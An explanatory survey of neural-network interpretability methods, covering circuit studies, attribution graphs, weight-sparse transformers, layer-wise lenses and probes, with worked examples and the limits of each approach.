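# Explaining trained neural networks: single-network, layer-by-layer and human-concept methods, and their limits

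## What a trained network contains and what an explanation must show

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It turns input numbers into output numbers. For example, it can turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for "dog", or the words of an unfinished sentence into a probability for each possible next word. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers step by step until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down how the finished network does its task. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work this out after training.

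Researchers with full access to a network can print every number in it. As Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations*, this is a complete explanation, but hardly one that a person can follow. Their example is ResNet, a popular image classifier that has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. A useful explanation is far shorter, so it leaves things out, and much of the argument in the field is about what researchers may leave out and still claim to have explained the network.

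### Units, layers and directions

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 outputs 5.5 when its inputs are 3 and 1. When the inputs are 1 and 3, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. Training sets the weights and biases but doesn't change the function.

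Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, although anyone who runs the network can inspect them. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer's activations for one input form a vector, or list of numbers, and its activations over a set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs.

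A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, such as unit 4 plus half of unit 9 minus unit 12, that researchers treat as one quantity. Single units are often poor objects of study because many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI* that interpretations of such units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. A direction may still clearly track a property that no single unit tracks.

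### The transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as a learned code for the token, and each layer changes it only by addition:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

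Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. The feed-forward block consists of ordinary units and works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final weight matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities for the next token (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

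For each position in a text, an attention head computes proportions, adding up to 1, over that position and all earlier ones. It computes them anew for every text. The head then multiplies the residual stream at each of those positions by a learned matrix, sums the results in those proportions, and adds the sum to the stream at the current position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides a head's weights into a query-key part, which determines the positions that information comes from, and an output-value part, which determines what information is added.

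Since everything enters the stream by addition, the final score of a word is a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token (setting aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation). A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head added directly to the score of "Paris". This figure leaves out any effect the head has by changing what later layers receive.

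*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the residual stream at hundreds of numbers per position in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. The paper also observes that the stream's individual coordinates are not special, because rotating the whole vector space and the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It is therefore probably pointless to ask what a single coordinate stands for, and more natural to look for meaningful directions. Single units in a feed-forward block are more likely to mean something on their own, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, because ReLU and similar functions act on each unit separately and so remove this freedom to rotate.

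### Instances, features and concepts

Every finding comes from a particular trained network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, uses the term model instance for a system with a specific architecture, set of starting weights and training dataset. Researchers study that instance with the weights that training produced. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights, so training the same architecture on the same data with two different seeds gives two model instances. According to Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, networks trained on the same data from different starting weights end up with very different weights but compute similar functions.

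A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a property that people can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "past tense". Researchers do not use the terms consistently. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "feature" for properties that a human can interpret, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also ties it to a human concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things that researchers call features. The broad definition above has the advantage of leaving open whether a network represents something that no human concept names, a possibility that the narrow definitions exclude by wording alone. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that researchers may manage to describe a feature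 even though people never reason with that concept and the description misses what the feature does in the computation.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and their connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Researchers have described circuits in real image and language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a layer's activations. To build one for the past tense, researchers might run a thousand sentences through the network, record one layer's activations and label each sentence as past tense or not. They would then train the classifier on the activations and labels, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.

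### Three approaches

In the single-network approach, researchers study one trained network to learn what each part does and how the parts together produce the network's behaviour. They break the network into components, form a hypothesis about the role of each, and test the hypotheses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this reverse engineering.

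Layer-by-layer methods analyse all of a layer's activations together. Researchers use probes to test what information is available at that depth, and similarity scores, most often centred kernel alignment (CKA), to measure how alike two layers or two networks are.

In the human-concept approach, researchers test whether and where a network represents properties that people already recognise. They search with labelled examples of a concept, or they extract candidate features without labels, often with a second network called a sparse autoencoder, and then look for matching concepts.

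In reverse engineering, researchers pick a part of the network and work out its role, whereas in a concept search they choose a role and look for the part that performs it. A concept search can therefore miss roles that the researchers didn't think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who searched such a model for "fin" and "scales" might well find both but would learn nothing about the fingers.

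These questions are older than today's networks. In the 1990s researchers converted networks with few layers into decision trees. Later methods did the same for deep networks, but the resulting trees were very large. According to Sharkey and colleagues, other early research built models simple enough to understand from the start. As networks grew, researchers turned to explaining single decisions, with methods that marked the pixels or words behind one output. They then began to study how a network solves a whole class of problems, which became known as mechanistic interpretability. Progress was disputed throughout. Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works and judged the state of the research "largely unproductive".

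### Two networks, one function

A small example shows why the choice of approach matters. Networks A and B each have two hidden units. For an input z between −1 and 1, A computes relu(z) + relu(−z), and B computes 2 relu(z) − relu(z + 1) + 1.

| z | A's units: relu(z), relu(−z) | A's output | B's units: relu(z), relu(z + 1) | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 and 0.4 | 0 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.6 |
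| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 and 1.6 | 1.2 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.6 |

Both networks output |z|, the absolute value of z, over the whole range. When z is at least −1, relu(z + 1) equals z + 1, so B's formula simplifies to 2 relu(z) − z, which is z for positive inputs and −z for negative ones.

A researcher who examined A would soon conclude that one unit measures positive inputs, the other measures negative inputs, and the output adds the two. This explanation is true of A but false of B, where no unit responds to negative inputs alone and the second unit grows steadily across the input range. Setting the second unit to zero also affects the two networks differently. A still answers correctly for every positive z, but B outputs 2 relu(z) + 1, which at z = 0.6 is 2.2 instead of the correct 0.6.

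Someone who looked only at whole layers would have noticed none of this. Within the range, B's second activation always equals A's first minus A's second plus 1, so a probe that computes a weighted sum plus a constant can do equally well on both networks. The statement "The hidden layer contains z and |z|" is true of both because it is less specific than a description of the individual units.

In larger networks, many different settings of the weights can produce the same function. Grigsby and colleagues start from two changes that never affect a ReLU network's output: reordering the units in a layer along with their connections, and multiplying everything that enters a unit by a positive number while dividing what leaves it by the same number. Many networks allow other changes that preserve the output. In experiments on networks with random starting weights, the chance that a network allowed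 no such additional changes fell towards zero as the researchers added layers, and rose when they increased the width and the number of inputs together. Two networks can compute the same function even with different numbers of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example of relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) and relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which are equal for every x although the first has two hidden layers and the second has one.

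Two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU, which can be analysed exactly. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse changes the hidden activations but not the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe used this freedom to choose weights for a network that still solved its task, but whose hidden activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. They also found that if the weights must be as small as possible, or if the network must withstand noise in its weights, the task data largely determine which inputs have similar hidden activations. Whether two trained networks actually differ inside therefore has to be tested by experiment.

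### Three demands on an explanation

A reader can ask three things of any explanation of a network: that the network uses the structure named (use), that this structure accounts for most of the network's behaviour (coverage), and that it is clear which other networks the explanation applies to (scope).

A probe alone cannot show that a network uses the information the probe detects. In network A, subtracting the second activation from the first gives z, including its sign, so a probe for the sign of z would score perfectly. But A's output does not depend on that sign. Swapping the activations 0.6 and 0 for 0 and 0.6 changes the probe's result from positive to negative, while the output stays at 0.6. A change like this to an activation or a weight, made to see its effect on the output, is called an intervention. In the standard example, from Räuker and colleagues, an image classifier should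 get worse at recognising dogs when researchers switch off a unit that robustly and uniquely detects them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies the same test to features, which should alter the related behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress them.

An explanation's coverage is how much of the network's behaviour someone could predict from the explanation alone. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the behaviour in more situations. They also note a trade-off, because the most accurate explanations are hard to read and the most readable ones often predict little. The choice of test inputs matters as much as the explanation itself. "A outputs relu(z)" is right for every positive number and wrong for every negative one, so a test on positive numbers alone would find no errors. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic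 Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a related term, faithfulness, as how well an explanation fits a model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures for faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems, so there is no agreed threshold for "most of the behaviour".

Scope is the requirement most easily overlooked, because a study of one model instance reads naturally as a study of language models in general. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Trott asks which other models have it and what would justify saying so. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same component in two models. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in models trained from different random seeds. Trott suggests comparing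 components by their function, their depth in the network, when they appear in training, how they connect to other components, or the region of weight space they occupy. Two networks can match on one of these criteria and differ on another.

An explanation can be narrow in scope and still be good. A company that wants to know why its deployed model fails on certain inputs needs an explanation of that model only. The explanation of network A was correct and covered every input. It would have been wrong only if its author had presented it as the way networks in general compute |z|.

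## Case studies: reverse-engineering one network

A basic question about a network is why it gave a particular output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) answered this for image classifiers with gradients. They calculated how fast the score for a class such as "dog" changes when each pixel changes slightly. The result is a saliency map, an image in which bright spots mark the pixels with large gradients.

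Gradients describe only very small changes, and this can mislead. The function f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, as if the input had nothing to do with the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used this example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to introduce integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline input x′, often a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

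IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's score, i numbers the pixels, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. With many pixels, the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). The attributions depend on the baseline. A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network recognised a penguin by its black feathers.

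Some saliency methods produce much the same map after researchers replace the trained weights with random ones. Even an accurate map shows only which pixels affected the score, not the steps the network took to compute it. In circuit studies, researchers try to identify those steps.

### Three early circuits

In *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Ten units in one of its layers respond to curved lines, each at its own angle. The researchers measured how these units responded to curves in every orientation, then examined the weights feeding into them. Early layers detect edges, and the next ones combine edges into lines and short curves. A curve detector has positive weights for short pieces that run along its curve and negative weights for pieces that bend the other way. As a test, the researchers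 set such weights by hand and got units that responded to curves much as the originals did.

That explains ten units, but not most of how the classifier identifies objects, or even all of its curve detection. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) searched for directions instead of units and found more curve detectors at angles the known ones didn't cover.

The second study has a much smaller subject and a more complete answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. People do this by adding and then subtracting 113 if necessary. The network instead represents each number as an angle:

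1. It converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It multiplies and combines these to get the angle of the sum, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder, and adds up the scores for several values of k.

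An example with a smaller modulus, 7, shows why using several values of k helps. The correct answer to 5 + 4 is then 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. With k = 1 alone, 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 come close with 0.62 each. Adding the scores for k = 3 raises the correct answer's total to 2, and no wrong answer gets above 0.40.

The trained network used five such frequencies, and a formula made of the matching cosines accounted for about 95% of the variance in its scores. The analysis gave less detail on how the ReLU units carry out the multiplication in step 2, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. In another follow-up, *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar small networks sometimes learn a different algorithm for the same sums.

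In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that mention two people. One of them begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model correctly gives "Mary", the indirect object, a higher probability than "John". The researchers replaced the activations of chosen heads with activations from other prompts and traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs the attention of a last group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" instead.

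The circuit kept 87% of the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" when the researchers fixed all other heads at average values. They left the feed-forward blocks running and didn't explain them. They also reported that the circuit and the full model still differed in stricter tests, which removed groups of heads from both. When they switched off the name movers, other heads took over much of their role.

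Researchers then automated the search for such circuits, at first using whole attention heads as the parts. But Sharkey and colleagues note that heads are polysemantic too, so a label like "name mover" may describe only one of a head's several functions. Most work since 2025 starts by looking for better parts than heads.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's method rebuilds part of the model out of features and traces the computation through the rebuilt version. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Circuit Tracing* on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

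The building block is a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict what a feed-forward block will output from what goes into it, with only a few features active at a time. (A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs the output from the output itself.) In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one:

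output of block ℓ ≈ W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains their learned contributions to block ℓ. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward blocks. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was correct but less than 80% confident, so the easiest tokens don't inflate the figure. Errors in early layers also affect all later layers.

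To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add an error node wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the true output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation divisors at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes contain whatever the features missed. The match also holds only for the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains for a similar construction.

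With attention fixed, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and tokens. Each contribution is the earlier node's activation times a weight. If a "Texas" feature had activation 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1.2. The attribution graph has an arrow for each contribution. Even short prompts can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the minor nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

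*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Haiku. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, one path leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin". There is also a more direct path to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

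Another prompt asks for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before it. Changing those features at the line break changed the final word, but the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether, in the other half, the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

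For 36 + 59, the graph splits into one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into such numbers.

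These interventions are the main evidence that the graphs describe Haiku and not just its replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's answers. Across many feature pairs, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

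According to Lindsey and colleagues, the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the circuits cover a small fraction of what the model does. The failures have identifiable causes:

- **Frozen attention.** A model reads "Aunt Sally" and later has to complete "Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but the interesting step is how the model found that word, and the step lies in the attention that the researchers froze. Multiple-choice questions fail in the same way.
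- **Error nodes.** On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.
- **Inactive features.** Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names switch off. A graph of active features leaves them out, though their silence may be the reason that the model answers at all.
- **Over-specific features.** Among twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

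The transcoder can also reproduce the network's activations through different steps from the ones the network uses. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged this repeated reinforcement into early features, which made the graph shorter but may have hidden a real process.

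Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, replicated and extended it. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to FLUX.1, an image generator, where transcoders matched or slightly outperformed sparse autoencoders in all six comparisons. Researchers have also begun to include attention in the graphs. The replacement model may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary feed-forward units form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits through the units directly. If this holds up, researchers can avoid reconstruction error, but they will again have to interpret polysemantic units.

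### From one prompt to the weights

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. A description of the weights would be more general, because the weights are the same on every prompt. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, which creates connections between unrelated features.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrates this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million "virtual" weights, which are direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" supports the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, but other paths outweigh it. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, equivalent to lowering the typical probability of the correct token by 1%.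 But a weight's size was a poor guide to its importance, and there were still more helpful virtual weights than parameters in the original model.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided much of this entanglement by training transformers in which most weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Units then have so few connections that the model can't easily spread one concept over many of them.

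The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average. A node is a single unit or one channel through which a layer reads or writes. The circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits from dense models with comparable loss on the training data. Deleting just the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance.

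The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Averaging weakens the signal as the list grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among a hundred, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. When Gao and colleagues tested such lists, the full model closed them wrongly, as did dense models of similar ability. Stray opening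 brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error.

Few circuits in language models have passed a test like this, where the explanation predicts a mistake nobody had been looking for. The examples are favourable, though, because the researchers chose them for their apparent simplicity. They worked out three circuits in detail, spending about a working day on each. In the bracket circuit, they left out 11 attention channels and 48 units that also belong to it. Harder tasks still involved polysemantic nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most advanced models.

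Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, and they call the results preliminary.

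*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication on short English stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one of three tasks. But it also questioned whether the circuits show what the model really does. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time even on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

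A simplified version of the indirect-object task gave a more worrying result. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so picking the pronoun that matches the first name works as well as picking the one that doesn't match the second. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches returned a circuit that failed almost completely on same-gender prompts. This replication set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and its author thinks averages might have produced more faithful circuits with around 100 nodes. The search is at fault, so the failures don't show that sparse training is a mistake. But they do show that a circuit can be small and perform well, which is what the search optimises for, without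 accurately describing the model.

Later work on sparse weights has had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed weights from already trained image models and found tidier weights but no simpler computation. The circuits contained fewer weights only because the whole network did, and they had as many nodes as before. This suggests that the gain in OpenAI's models may depend on training them to be sparse from the start, though the two studies also used different types of model.

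The newest attempt, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026), keeps the model dense and splits up its weights. It applies a method called VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It is meant to split the weights so that, for any given input, all but a few of these matrices can be removed without changing the output.

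VPD checks that supposedly idle pieces are really idle by searching, during training, for the combination of them whose removal does the most damage. This addresses the weakness in the search for sparse circuits, which could choose to delete nodes whose effects happened to cancel. The decomposition doesn't yet withstand VPD's search as well as its developers would like. The step that groups pieces into larger components also misses circuits that work across several positions in a text, such as the indirect-object circuit. The network studied has 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small.

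### What one network can establish

A single case is enough to refute a general claim. In the rhyming study, changing a feature at the line break of one couplet changed the rhyme. This makes it hard to defend the previously reasonable view that a model trained to predict one word at a time never prepares a later word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs in this sense. The result remains true when newer models come out, and it doesn't depend on how many other models prepare words in advance.

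Once researchers understand a mechanism in one network, they can test whether others use it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by remainders, such as the last digit, in a way that fits the small network's trigonometric method. Ameisen and colleagues compared the addition features they found in Haiku with this result. The features partly match it, but some, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, have no description in terms of angles.

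A single case can't show how common a mechanism is, and the published cases are not a random sample. Researchers publish the behaviours their tools can handle, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their selection. Their figure of one quarter describes only the prompts they tried, so it can't be read as a share of Haiku's behaviour overall.

The choice of inputs similarly limits what can be concluded about a network's components. Wang and colleagues established what 26 attention heads do in sentences about Mary and John. Gao and colleagues tested their quotation-mark nodes on ordinary code and found that only some kept a single meaning. A component's label from one task is therefore a guess about its role in another, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

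## Reading one network layer by layer

Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so researchers can stop after any layer and examine what the stream contains at that depth. The simplest way is to treat that layer as the last. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips all the remaining layers and applies the network's final steps directly:

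LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

Here h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, and W_U is the output matrix, which produces the token scores, or logits.

Suppose a network is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". For simplicity, suppose also that the stream has only two coordinates and that normalisation changes nothing. The output matrix uses the first coordinate as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "8". If the stream is (3, 1) halfway through the network, the lens gives "spider". If later layers add (−1, 4), the stream becomes (2, 5) and the network outputs "8".

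The lens works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. If they stored these two values in the opposite order, as (1, 3), the lens would show "8" too early. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, it consistently favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By the same measure, a small and a large model from the Pythia family differ by 0.0068 bits.

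Their correction, the tuned lens, first translates the stream into the last layer's coordinates:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ, trained to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the network's final output. In the example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would restore "spider". A matrix and vector trained on one layer usually work almost as well on neighbouring layers, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually with depth.

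However, training the tuned lens to match the final output can make it skip intermediate steps. The final output for this prompt is "8", so a matrix that turns the spider coordinate directly into a score for "8" fits the target better than one that shows "spider". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead this way, and that they find even the logit lens more useful for seeing intermediate steps.

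They propose a third version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. The J-lens averages the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the final layer over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The spider direction raises the score of "8" in a question about legs, but it has that effect in few other texts. Averaging should therefore leave mainly its general tendency to make the model say "spider", now or later in the text. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The two lenses agree in the last few layers. The J-lens stays readable at earlier layers, but both give mostly noise in the first third of the network.

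Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". None of the relevant numbers appeared in the first third of the layers. At about 71% of the depth, the top number was 21, the sum in brackets. The next step, 42, replaced it at about 79%, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Interventions on the activations confirmed that the model used each number at these depths.

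The spider example also comes from this study. When the researchers replaced the model's "spider" direction with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### What lies outside the words

A lens can only show the part of an activation that corresponds to words. To measure the size of that part, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation by a sum of at most about 25 J-lens directions with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. In any layer, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. Even for a vector extracted to represent a single concept, typically only 6–7% of the variance lay in the J-space.

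That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. In one test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept vectors brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

Other behaviour depends on activity outside the J-space. In one test, researchers swapped the model's "Spanish" direction for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a well-known author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width even though no character count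 appeared in the lens. Removing the strongest J-space directions across many layers cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but left scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test almost unchanged.

The study compares the J-space to the "global workspace", a theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning. The measurements don't depend on that comparison. The basic J-lens covers only concepts that are single tokens. Where the lens detects nothing, as in the early layers, such content may be absent or the lens may have missed it. Swaps worked poorly for number words, and all the models tested were Anthropic's.

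### The most useful layers

Probes can test for properties that the lenses don't show. As Belrose and colleagues note, Alain and Bengio used probes in 2016, training a separate classifier at each layer of an image network. *Layer by Layer* (2025) took vectors from every layer of three language models and measured how well they worked for other tasks, such as classifying texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for transformers and for Mamba, a model with a different architecture.

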